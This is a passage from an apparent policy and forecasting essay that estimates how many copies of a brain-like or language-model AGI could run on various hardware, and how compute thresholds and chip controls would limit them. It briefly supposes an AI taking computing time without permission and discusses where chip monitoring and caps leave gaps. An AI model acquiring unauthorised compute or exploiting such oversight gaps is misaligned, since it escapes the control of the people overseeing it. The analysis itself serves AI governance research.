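| 15,000 tokens | 5 GB | 100 | 4 | 4,200 |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 11 | 3 | 490 |
| 1 million tokens | 328 GB | 1 | 1 | 57 |

At devrandom's rate of 2,000 tokens per second per chip, the server could run 1,600 copies at 10 tokens per second each. If each copy has to hold 15,000 tokens in memory, the server has room for only 100. The cluster that trained Llama 3 70B has about 3,000 such servers, so it could hold 300,000 copies, compared with 4.7 million without the memory limit. But each of the 300,000 could run at up to 42 tokens per second, so together they could do as much work as 1.3 million copies at 10 tokens per second. The memory limit therefore reduces the total work by a factor of about four. If each copy had to hold 128,000 tokens, the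 cluster would have room for only 33,000.

The memory each copy needs depends as much on the model's design as on its size. *PackKV* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, an older Meta model, needs 14 GB for its parameters but 50 GB of private memory for 100,000 tokens. Llama 3 70B is ten times as large but needs about a third less memory per token, because groups of its internal components share stored results. DeepSeek-V2 compresses these results and needs only 69,120 bytes per token. If Llama 3 70B needed that little, the server could hold 474 copies instead of 100.

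Sharing parameters also saves time, because a chip takes hundreds of times longer to read a parameter than to do one copy's arithmetic with it. Engineers call it batching when the chip uses each parameter it reads for many copies. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the best batch size for short texts:

best batch = bytes per parameter × FLOP/s / (2 × bytes read per second)

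An H100 with 16-bit parameters spends as long computing as it does reading the parameters when it runs 2 × 9.9e14 / (2 × 3.35e12), or about 295, copies at once. Running fewer copies uses more chip time per token without producing tokens any sooner, and running more slows every copy while the chip time per token stays the same. Batching helps much less when texts are long, because the chip must read each copy's private memory separately.

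A single copy of a language model can use less than 1% of a chip's arithmetic capacity. Spreading the model over more chips makes each copy faster only up to a point. In Erdil's simpler model, Llama 3 70B would reach its top speed of roughly 240 tokens per second on about 26 H100s, and each token would cost about three times the minimum. That cost assumes a full batch of 295 copies, so a builder with work for only a few copies would pay far more per token for the same speed.

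### Copies that keep learning

Copies of today's language models can share one set of parameters because running a model doesn't change them. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be different. In a note added to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he describes learning during use as "absolutely critical for real AGI." Copies that have learned different things no longer have the same parameters. In the server example, the number of copies would fall from 100 to four. Batching would no longer work either, and total output would drop from 4,200 tokens per second to fewer than 200.

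Copies could avoid this if they could pool what they learn. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom counts such pooling as a major advantage of AI over people, because whatever one copy learns can go to all the others. A commenter objected that separately learned updates don't combine well. Training a model on one task slightly damages its performance on others, so a builder probably couldn't merge a million separately trained models into one model of the same size that matched each of them at its own task.

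Another commenter replied that AI companies already merge updates whenever they train on more than one chip. Each chip works out changes from its own batch of data, and the system combines them. The chips don't need to be exactly synchronized, and DeepMind trained its game-playing program AlphaZero with many instances playing at once. The commenter proposed a similar arrangement for deployed copies of an AI. When a copy met something new or difficult, it would send a few kilobytes of text to a central group of a few thousand chips. These would keep training the model and send the changes back, so that no copy was more than a few hours out of date.

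The first commenter answered that in ordinary training all the chips work on samples of the same data, whereas copies in different jobs would need to specialise. For example, a model trained only on DNA sequences should predict them better than a model of the same size also trained on computer code. The reply was that specialists could still share updates within each speciality. devrandom thought that most of what a copy finds out isn't worth learning permanently, and that one shared update an hour might be enough.

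Both sides have a point, because they describe different ways of learning. Combining frequent small changes to one shared model works well and is how companies train models now. Merging models that have learned separately for months is much harder. The commenters' remedies, such as training a new model to imitate all the specialists, require extra computing or produce a larger system.

Even successful merging wouldn't always restore the saving in memory. If copies change their own parameters all day and merge them at night, each still needs its own full set during the day, so the server holds only four copies. In the central scheme, the copies have identical parameters between updates, so the server still holds 100, but no copy can learn anything permanently until the next update.

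As a compromise, each copy could store only its differences from the shared model. If these took up 1% as much memory as the parameters, or 1.4 GB, the server could hold 78 copies. If they took up 10%, it could hold 26. The number of learning copies a builder could run would then depend on how much of a brain-like AI's network changes in a day.

### How much memory a brain-like copy needs

Private parameters would matter less if they took up little space. Byrnes first put the limit on what an adult brain stores at 100 billion bits, or about 10 GB, and later raised it to about 100 GB. He based the lower figure on a guess that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a language model also has, such as grammar and facts about celebrities, and that this knowledge would compress to about 1 GB. He also noted that a person would accumulate 10 GB by permanently storing 100 bits every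 second for 25 years, which seemed high to him.

Whether each copy needs 10 GB or 100 GB of memory matters for the small clusters Byrnes has in mind. Ten H100s are fast enough to run 100 copies if each needs 1e14 FLOP/s, but their 800 GB of memory would hold only 80 separate copies at 10 GB each, or eight at 100 GB each. A 100 GB copy wouldn't fit in the memory of one gaming card, although Byrnes thinks future researchers would have many ways around the problem.

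Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, argued that training a general AI would take about 1,000 chips instead of one because of its memory needs, not its arithmetic, according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. A commenter on the post estimated that running such an AI would take a similar number, since storing 68 trillion connections at one byte each takes 68 terabytes, which would need about 960 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

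Cannell's objection, in Byrnes's summary, is that a compact memory takes more computing to use, so an AI with the brain's knowledge compressed into 10 GB would need more than 1e14 FLOP/s to think with it. Byrnes replied that the brain doesn't seem to save any arithmetic by using so many synapses. He estimated that GPT-3 needs about 3e11 FLOP for something like a single thought, while the language areas of the cortex use about 3e12. The usual rule of six operations per parameter puts GPT-3 closer to 1e12, which brings the two estimates closer together. That still supports Byrnes, but comparing one thought in a brain with one step of GPT-3 is very rough.

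Memory reading speed could be a bigger problem than storage. Byrnes's gaming card can read 1e12 bytes per second, so it could go through 10 GB of memory 100 times a second, which he thinks is plenty. With 100 GB, it could do so only ten times a second. He also argues that people use only a small part of what they know at any moment. Another commenter thought that each operation would need about one new byte from memory. If so, a single copy at 1e14 FLOP/s would need 100 gaming cards, and ten H100s could run only a third of a copy instead of 100 copies.

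If Cannell is right about memory, ten chips would be too few to train a brain-like AI, but the hardware that could train one might still run many copies. A thousand H100s can perform 1e18 FLOP/s, enough arithmetic for 1,000 copies at Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s each. The cluster might run hundreds of copies if they shared one enormous set of parameters, but only one if each copy needed its own set.

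### Savings after training

The first working version of a model can usually be changed to run with less computing. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger or slower one. Forethought describes how DeepMind used it in AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The program first chose its moves with a long search that ran its neural network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the result of the search in a single step, and repeated the process with the improved network. Similarly, a company can have a reasoning model write long solutions and train another model to reach the answers more directly. The company runs the long reasoning once, during training, and every copy needs less computing afterwards.

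Two results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, suggest how fast such improvements happen. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. If prices reflect the computing used, the same chips could do about three times as much of this work.

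Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold per year. At that rate, two to three years of decline would offset a hundredfold increase in cost from longer reasoning. Part of the decline comes from newer chips, which don't help a builder who keeps the old ones. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and that very small models may never be good at general tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running one set of benchmarks fell 73-fold per year, but the estimate ranged from 27-fold to 32,000-fold depending on how a few unusual models were weighted.

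Lower numerical precision saves memory. Storing Llama 3 70B's parameters at 8 bits instead of 16 frees 70 GB on the server, which raises the number of copies from 100 to 114. Reducing the private memory to 4 bits as well raises the number to 456. Singh finds that simple methods lose quality increasingly fast below 4 bits, so most of this gain can't be repeated by lowering precision further.

Better serving software can achieve similar savings without changing the model's answers. Older systems reserved a large block of memory for each request and wasted 60% to 80% of it. Newer systems assign memory in small pieces as each copy needs it, and waste less than 4%. On the example server, this raises the number of copies from about 30 to 96. Most companies already use this method. Copies working on the same project can also share the stored results for any opening text they have in common. If the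 first 10,000 of each copy's 15,000 tokens were the same, the server could hold about 300 copies at full precision.

A brain-like AI might have to give up some learning to benefit from compression and shared parameters. Byrnes thinks a builder can remove much of a learner's spare capacity once training is over. A compressed copy would need less memory but have less room to learn. The builder could also let only a few copies keep learning and freeze the rest, which would share one set of parameters. With 100 GB of parameters, ten H100s would hold eight learning copies but might run close to 100 frozen ones if each needed little memory of its own.

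## Whether the builder is limited to the hardware used for training

The formula N = C / (r × T) gives the number of copies that fit on the chips used in the final training run. A builder who has other chips, or can get them, can run more. This matters most when training takes few chips. Byrnes expects ten H100s to be enough to train a brain-like AI, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each used the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates.

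### A company that already has the chips

If one of the large AI companies is the first to find the training method that needs little compute, it can run P / r copies, where P is the combined speed of all the chips it controls and r is the speed each copy needs. This number doesn't depend on how much compute training took or how many of the chips were used for it. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list was xAI's Colossus 1, which had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. At their rated speed these perform about 1e20 FLOP/s, enough for 100,000 copies if r is 1e15 and a million if r is 1e14. The record for the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since then.

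These figures use the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, which for an H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second (about 2e15). If a brain-like AI worked well at that precision, the same chips could run twice as many copies.

A company in this position would have a hardware overhang because companies had already bought large numbers of chips for language models. A company that builds a general AI from language models would also have an overhang, but it buys many of its chips to train that AI. The less hardware the new method needs for training, the larger the overhang. If training takes ten H100s, a data centre with 100,000 can run 10,000 times as many copies as the training hardware.

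The company would have to take the chips away from other work. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its computing for research and training and the rest for running models. If it kept serving its customers and moved only the research and training half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to the new AI, it could run about 870,000 copies at r = 1e15, or 8.7 million at r = 1e14.

A small builder may also own more chips than the final training run needed, because it had to find the method by experiment. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other companies. The BlueDot participants, who estimated the number of copies in late 2024, gave the example of a company that uses only a tenth of its computing for training and can therefore run ten times as many copies as its training hardware alone could. A start-up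 that ran ten experiments at once, each on ten H100s, would own 100 of these chips, worth $3.4 million at the 2022 price, and could run 100 to 1,000 copies.

### A method that first works badly

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who commented on *Foom & Doom 1*, expects early brain-like AI to need far more computing than a human brain does in a lifetime. He argued that people will have a weak version of any new approach before they have an efficient one. He also argued that someone will get useful results by running the weak version on a very large cluster, more than a year before a gaming card is enough to train a superintelligence. The data centres built for language models would be available for this.

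If r is 1e14, training a version that needs 1,000 times the computing of a 20-year upbringing would take 52,000 H100s two weeks. Those chips could run 520,000 copies if only training needs the extra computing, but 520 if running each copy also takes 1,000 times as much.

The low number of copies is temporary, because the builder keeps the cluster and can run more copies on it as the algorithm improves. The table shows how the number changes as the AI becomes more efficient to run.

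| Computing per copy, compared with a brain | H100s per copy | Copies on 52,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | 100 | 520 |
| 100 times as much | 10 | 5,200 |
| 10 times as much | 1 | 52,000 |
| The same | 0.1 | 520,000 |

The number of copies doubles about every five weeks if researchers take a year to remove all the waste, and every six months if they take five years. Greenblatt thinks that this work will take a while and that the shortage of chips will probably limit the new approach in the meantime.

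Byrnes thinks it would take very little work to turn a version that looks unimpressive into an efficient one. In his view, a brain-like system missing an essential part would fail at everything language models can't already do, rather than work as an inefficient general AI, so few people would notice it. Once it did something impressive, nearly all the parts would be in place, and researchers who got stuck could look up the missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. He also argues that anyone who expects slow progress has to say what would cause the delay, and he can't think of anything that would.

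Another commenter suggested this could happen because the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations, since evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful. If there are 20 and each is hard to find, researchers who had only some of them might get a general AI that was extremely expensive to run. Someone else replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

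The steam engine comparison supports Byrnes only if researchers succeed by copying the brain. If they develop their own methods and borrow from neuroscience when they get stuck, they will probably build working but inefficient versions first, as they did with language models. Greenblatt adds that they could combine an early brain-like system with language models, which would make it useful sooner. Byrnes doubts this would help, because he thinks the cortex's learning algorithm is the only part of the brain that AI researchers don't already know how to imitate.

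They also disagree about what happens after an AI reaches human level. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, which he says took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to get far beyond it. Greenblatt replied that programs for chess and Go took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates from AlphaGo Zero's training records that going from a skilled player to one far better than any human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. For a brain-like AI that reached skilled human level on ten H100s, the same increase would require 300 to 3,000 H100s if the training time stayed the same. That cluster would still be small, but it could run 300 to 30,000 copies, provided the better AI needed no more computing per copy.

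The AI might also reduce the amount of computing it needs. In a discussion of the BlueDot estimates, one commenter expected the first general AI to use absurd amounts of computing, but thought it would find the easy savings within hours or days. Another replied that AI companies already employ outstanding researchers and don't see such sudden gains, so one more Einstein would speed them up only slightly. Who is right depends partly on how many copies the cluster can run, since 520 copies would add hundreds of researchers rather than one.

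### A small builder that rents

If a small group finds an efficient method first, it can still rent chips. Byrnes made this point to the BlueDot participants, who had assumed that the first general AI would run only on its builder's own hardware. An AI that can do any remote job turns computing time into income, so its owner can pay more for a chip than customers who use it for less valuable work. The owner keeps spending that income on more chips until the AI runs on most of the world's supply. If two companies have such an AI, they bid against each other, but the chips run general AIs whichever company wins. For nearly all planning purposes, Byrnes would therefore estimate the number of copies by dividing all the world's computing power, including home computers, by 1e14 FLOP/s. Copies could also spread without anyone paying rent if someone stole the model or an AI took computing time without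 permission.

The participants thought that competition would keep a company from getting many chips beyond its own. They also expected some capacity to be committed to long contracts. A commenter who agreed added that customers need time to decide to hire an AI, however cheap it is, and that cloud companies can rent out only the capacity they haven't already promised. He expected the first round of renting to add only a small share of the world's chips, although even that could greatly increase the number of copies.

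Competition has been a weaker barrier than the participants expected. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, by then equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to its rival Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second xAI site. Google also rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it.

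Availability is a more serious problem. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a small builder would depend on a few sellers, most of which develop AI themselves. The chips are also in short supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes demand for the output of AI models as growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

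Secrecy could also keep the number of copies low. The participants expected a government to run a general AI only on computers it controlled, and Byrnes agreed that a government or company worried about theft might do this. He expected this to last only a few months. He thought it would matter mainly if the owner used the time to change what came afterwards, for example by making the world safe from more dangerous AIs. He doubted anyone could do that, even with millions of obedient copies.

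The participants thought the period might be longer. They listed several things that could stop AI from improving once it reached human level, including a technical plateau, a government pause, a war over Taiwan that cut off the chip supply, and restraint by the companies. Byrnes replied that most of these would delay the next AI but wouldn't stop anyone from running the existing one on existing chips. He is right about the plateau and the war. A government pause could limit the number of copies, but only if it covered running models as well as training them.

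Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things, either the copies one builder controls or all the copies in the world. Competition between builders limits only the first number. The participants were mainly interested in what one builder has at the start. Byrnes accepted that as a reasonable question, although he thought the answer would soon be out of date.

A builder that rents chips also needs money to run the AI after training it. A reader asked Karnofsky what would happen if a developer had rented its chips and spent 99% of its budget on training. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative training run would probably pay at least as much again once it had produced a transformative AI. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so before long someone would be able to afford twice the cost of training.

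By Karnofsky's estimate, a second budget of the same size would pay for several hundred million copy-years. For a brain-like AI, it would pay for only 20 copy-years, but that budget would be tiny. Renting one H100 for 20 years costs about $620,000 at advertised late-2026 prices, and investors could easily provide a hundred times as much.

### How fast rented copies could multiply

In mid-October 2026, the price of renting an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A small new customer would probably have to pay the advertised price.

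Suppose a builder has a working brain-like AI and $25,400, which is enough to rent ten H100s for a 30-day month. Each copy needs one chip. Customers pay $30 an hour, and the builder finds paid work for half of each copy's hours, so a chip earns $15 an hour on average. The customers pay a month after the work is finished, and the builder then spends all the money on renting more chips for another month. Each dollar of rent therefore comes back as $4.25 after two months, and

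chips after n rounds = 10 × (15 / 3.53)^n

If r is 1e14 instead of 1e15, each chip runs ten copies and earns $150 an hour, so the money grows about 42-fold each round.

| Months since the start | Copies, r = 1e15 | Copies, r = 1e14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 42 | 4,200 |
| 4 | 180 | 180,000 |
| 6 | 770 | 7.7 million |
| 12 | 59,000 | more than all the world's AI chips could run |

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. At the transaction price of $2.74, the builder would have 270,000 copies after a year at r = 1e15, instead of 59,000. If the money took six months to come back instead of two, the builder would have only 180 copies. Borrowing would remove most of that delay. With $100 million from investors, the builder could rent about 39,000 H100s for a month, or 3,200 for a year.

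The numbers for r = 1e14 stop being realistic within a few months. By month six the builder would need 770,000 H100s, more than xAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's recent growth is a better guide to what a large and very successful customer can get. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. It spent about $3 billion on computing in that quarter and was reportedly headed for $6 billion in the next. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the figure for the third quarter at nearly $10 billion. Spending roughly tripled in half a year, and some of the increase probably went to higher prices, since the cost of renting chips had risen by about 30% by May. By comparison, even in the r = 1e15 example, the number of chips grows almost ninefold in three months.

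A builder with a few hundred chips could grow much faster than Anthropic, because it would need only a tiny part of the market. Finding customers wouldn't necessarily slow it down. In the r = 1e15 example, 59,000 copies earn about $640 million a month, or $7.6 billion a year, while Anthropic added $21 billion to its annualised revenue in a single quarter. But with millions of copies, the builder would probably have to accept lower wages for their work as well as higher rents for chips.

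Byrnes's argument about outbidding other customers is weaker now that language models do skilled work. In the example, the builder can pay up to $15 an hour for a chip before it loses money. Milkweed estimated that a language model on one H100 can do the work of two people, which would earn $30 an hour on the same assumptions. Customers running language models would therefore outbid the owner of a brain-like AI with an r of 1e15, except for jobs that language models can't do. With an r of 1e14, the owner could pay up to $150 an hour and would usually outbid them.

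Byrnes doesn't expect a small builder to grow in this way. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that developers whose method needs so few chips will feel little pressure to earn money, and that their engineers will see more value in improving the AI than in selling its services. He thinks superintelligence may well arrive while they are still testing. In that case, the number of copies could stay small during development and rise suddenly afterwards.

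### All the AI chips in the world

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of 16 million H100s by the third quarter of 2025 and about 20 million by the end of the year. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Multiplying the 16 million by 2.6 gives about 42 million H100 equivalents in late 2026, or 4.2e22 FLOP/s.

The total isn't equally available to everyone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. The table uses these shares to estimate how many copies different sets of hardware could run.

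| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Copies, r = 1e15 | Copies, r = 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's small training cluster | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| China, late 2026 | 4 million | 4 million | 40 million |
| United States, late 2026 | 30 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| World, late 2026 | 42 million | 42 million | 420 million |

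Working around the clock, the copies in the last row would work as many hours as about 180 million to 1.8 billion full-time workers. In practice there would be fewer copies. If the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, the world could run 17 million to 170 million. Memory could lower the count further. An H100 has 80 GB, so if each copy needed 100 GB of its own, the numbers for r = 1e14 would fall to roughly those for r = 1e15.

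The total is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that makers have delivered, including some that data centres haven't installed yet, and most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It covers only the largest makers of specialised AI chips and leaves out the gaming cards that Byrnes would include. In early 2023 he cited sales of 130,000 RTX 4090 cards. Those could run only about 110,000 copies at r = 1e14, but people have bought many more gaming cards since.

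A single builder would need years to get most of these chips, even if it grew faster than the market. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which two leading companies start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's supply triples. They reach 40% after two and a half years and 80% after about five. General AIs could occupy most of the world's chips sooner if many companies ran them, as Byrnes expects.

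Ten years earlier the limit was far lower. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts estimated the computing power of all the world's hardware at 2e20 to 1.5e21 FLOP/s. Using a median estimate of 1e18 FLOP/s for a brain, she concluded that someone who acquired all of that hardware would gain only about as many minds as Facebook could hire. With an r of 1e14 to 1e15, the same hardware could have run between 200,000 and 15 million copies. By 2024, Colossus 1 alone had half the computing power of Grace's lower estimate for the whole world, though the comparison favors AI chips, which get part of their speed from using less precise numbers.

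In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the growth in hardware was a reason to develop general AI soon. He wrote that an earlier arrival would probably mean a slower takeoff, because the overhang would be smaller. Byrnes answered in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that this is a weak argument if one gaming card can run a general AI, since the world already has a huge overhang. Altman has a point about the number of copies, because a two-year delay will raise the maximum almost sevenfold if the supply of chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. But Byrnes is right about dangers that one or a few copies could cause, such as designing a pandemic, because enough chips to run that many copies have existed for years.

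## What limits on running hardware could achieve

Governments can regulate a general AI when someone trains it or when someone runs it. The EU's AI Act focuses mainly on training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if training it took more than 1e25 FLOP (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Training an AI for the length of a human upbringing would take 6e22 FLOP if r is 1e14, or 6e23 if r is 1e15. The EU threshold is 160 times the first figure, 16 times the second, and 500 times the 2e22 FLOP that Byrnes forecasts.

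### Thresholds on training

The EU uses a lower compute threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* reports that the European Commission raised it from 1e22 to 1e23 FLOP in its final guidelines.

Two proposals go further and would ban training above a set amount of compute. Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, gives 1e27 FLOP as an example of such a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 1e22.

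The table shows how many 20-year upbringings would fit under each threshold.

| Threshold | Training compute | Status | Upbringings, r = 1e14 | Upbringings, r = 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI proposal, monitoring | 1e22 FLOP | proposed | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| EU, general-purpose model | 1e23 FLOP | in force | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| MIRI proposal, ban | 1e24 FLOP | proposed | 16 | 1.6 |
| EU, systemic risk | 1e25 FLOP | in force | 160 | 16 |
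| US executive order of 2023 | 1e26 FLOP | rescinded | 1,600 | 160 |
| Aguirre's example cap | 1e27 FLOP | proposed | 16,000 | 1,600 |

Only MIRI's monitoring threshold would catch an upbringing-sized run at both values of r.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk when its training compute is below 1e25 FLOP. That could work for a small company that sells a strikingly capable AI, but not for one still testing its AI in private, because the Commission would first have to learn that the AI exists. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that experts and EU governments wanted the threshold updated because tens of models were about to pass it. The Commission hadn't committed to an update, but one made for that reason would presumably raise the threshold, leaving small runs further below it.

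In the United States, small builders can escape regulation because their revenue is low. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with ten chips and no customers would therefore be exempt, however capable its AI was.

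Inference scaling also weakens training thresholds, because a language model can stay below a threshold during training and make up for it by reasoning longer on each task. In an essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of a model trained with 1e24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more running compute and performs like one trained with 1e27, which is 1,000 times more training compute. His rule of thumb would put the gain at about 630 times.

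Because scores level off as models use more tokens, Ruiloba Portilla is less worried about such large gains and concludes that training thresholds are still useful. Smaller gains are realistic, but they reduce the number of copies that can run. By Ord's rule, matching a model with ten times the training compute would cut the number of copies on the same chips to 1/27 of what it was. A limit on running hardware would therefore still restrict a builder who used inference scaling to get around a limit on training.

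Ord considered adding running compute to the thresholds, but saw that regulators could then no longer classify each model just once, because the same model would be above the threshold in one use and below it in another.

### Why chips are easier to control

A trained model is a file, so anyone who has it can copy it and send it anywhere. Training data and algorithms spread just as easily. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes expects the parameters of a trained general AI to end up on the dark web eventually, even if only a few closely watched companies can train one. Anyone who obtained them could skip the training but would still need chips to run the copies.

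Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines needed to make those processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips use. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments could monitor new production fairly easily, although China is building its own supply chain.

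A builder who wants many copies also needs somewhere to house the chips. If r is 1e14, running 100,000 copies takes 10,000 H100s, which would cost $340 million at $34,000 each and draw about 10 megawatts. If r is 1e15, it takes 100,000 H100s, which would cost $3.4 billion and draw about 100 megawatts. The next table shows how many copies clusters of different sizes could run and how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find those clusters.

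| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Copies, r = 1e15 | Copies, r = 1e14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | easy | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10,000 | probably fairly easy | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | unclear | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Under 100 | possibly quite difficult | under 100 | under 1,000 |

Ten H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so power use wouldn't give them away.

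Governments have some experience controlling chips, mainly through American export controls, and not all of it is encouraging. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he was unaware of any diversion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Earlier that year he had told Bloomberg that he had counted every chip Nvidia shipped to the company. The case is unresolved, but if the allegation is true, a large seller lost track of chips it had sold to a known customer. Tracking thousands of buyers with ten chips each would be harder.

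Chips could also be built to enforce limits, for example by shutting down without regular permission from a regulator. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing mechanisms that can resist tampering by governments would take two to five years. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress and thought the estimate still applied. Until such mechanisms exist, inspectors have to know where the chips are.

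A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the federal government's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit the inputs they use to develop frontier models. Those inputs could include chips. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Limits on development inputs also wouldn't necessarily restrict how many chips a company uses to run a finished model.

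### A cap on running compute

Besides capping training compute, the example in Aguirre's proposal would ban any system that runs at more than 1e20 FLOP/s. This allows 100,000 copies at r = 1e15 FLOP/s per copy, or a million at r = 1e14. The cap equals the rated speed of 100,000 H100s, the number in Colossus 1 in September 2024.

The same cap would allow many more copies of a language model. A copy of GPT-5 that uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token and generates 10 tokens per second needs 1e12 to 6e12 FLOP/s. The cap would allow 17 million to 100 million such copies if the chips reached their rated speed. A regulator who wanted to limit the number of copies would have to know r for each model.

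The number also depends on what counts as one system. Aguirre's simple approximation counts the full speed of the cluster that runs the model, while his exact definition counts all the computing that could have affected a given output. Under the exact definition, copies that pass results to one another would count as one system, because each copy's output depends on the others' work. Copies doing unrelated jobs would count separately, so the cap would not limit their total number.

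Aguirre counts the compute used to train a large model toward the training total of a small model trained to imitate it. A company therefore couldn't stay under the training cap by using a larger model to write a smaller one's training data.

For brain-like AI, both caps are far too high to keep the number of copies small. Hardware running at 1e20 FLOP/s could do the computation for a 20-year upbringing in under 11 minutes if r is 1e14, or in under two hours if r is 1e15, assuming the learning could be divided among that many chips. Limiting a builder to 100 copies would require a running cap of 1e16 FLOP/s if r is 1e14, or 1e17 FLOP/s if r is 1e15, which are 10,000 and 1,000 times lower than 1e20.

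Aguirre would let an international agency lower the caps as algorithms improve. He would also require smaller clusters, down to 1e18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s), to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. A builder with a cluster just under that threshold could still run almost 1,000 to 10,000 copies without permission.

FLOP/s is an imperfect unit for limits on running hardware. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that it measures a chip's theoretical performance and becomes harder to compare across chips as their designs diverge. A builder could choose chips that run unusually many copies of an AI for their rated FLOP/s.

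### The MIRI treaty proposal

MIRI's draft treaty sets a much lower limit on unmonitored hardware, at 16 H100-equivalents per cluster, or 1.6e16 FLOP/s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections to each other or work together over a network. Three eight-H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, but two would not. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

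Within 120 days, each country would have to find all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and countries would update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Inspectors would monitor their use with cameras, measurements of power use and possibly devices that can switch chips off remotely.

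The largest cluster outside this system could run 16 copies at r = 1e15 or 160 at r = 1e14. Memory could lower the 160 figure. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB, enough for only 12 copies if each needs 100 GB of its own.

The treaty is mainly meant to prevent dangerous training, and it would let monitored data centres keep running as many copies of existing models as their chips allow. Scher and colleagues write that once someone has trained an AI that is dangerous to run, governments would have to control running as well, which would take more invasive measures. Registering the hardware would still help, because inspectors who saw an unapproved AI running in a large data centre could order the owner to stop it.

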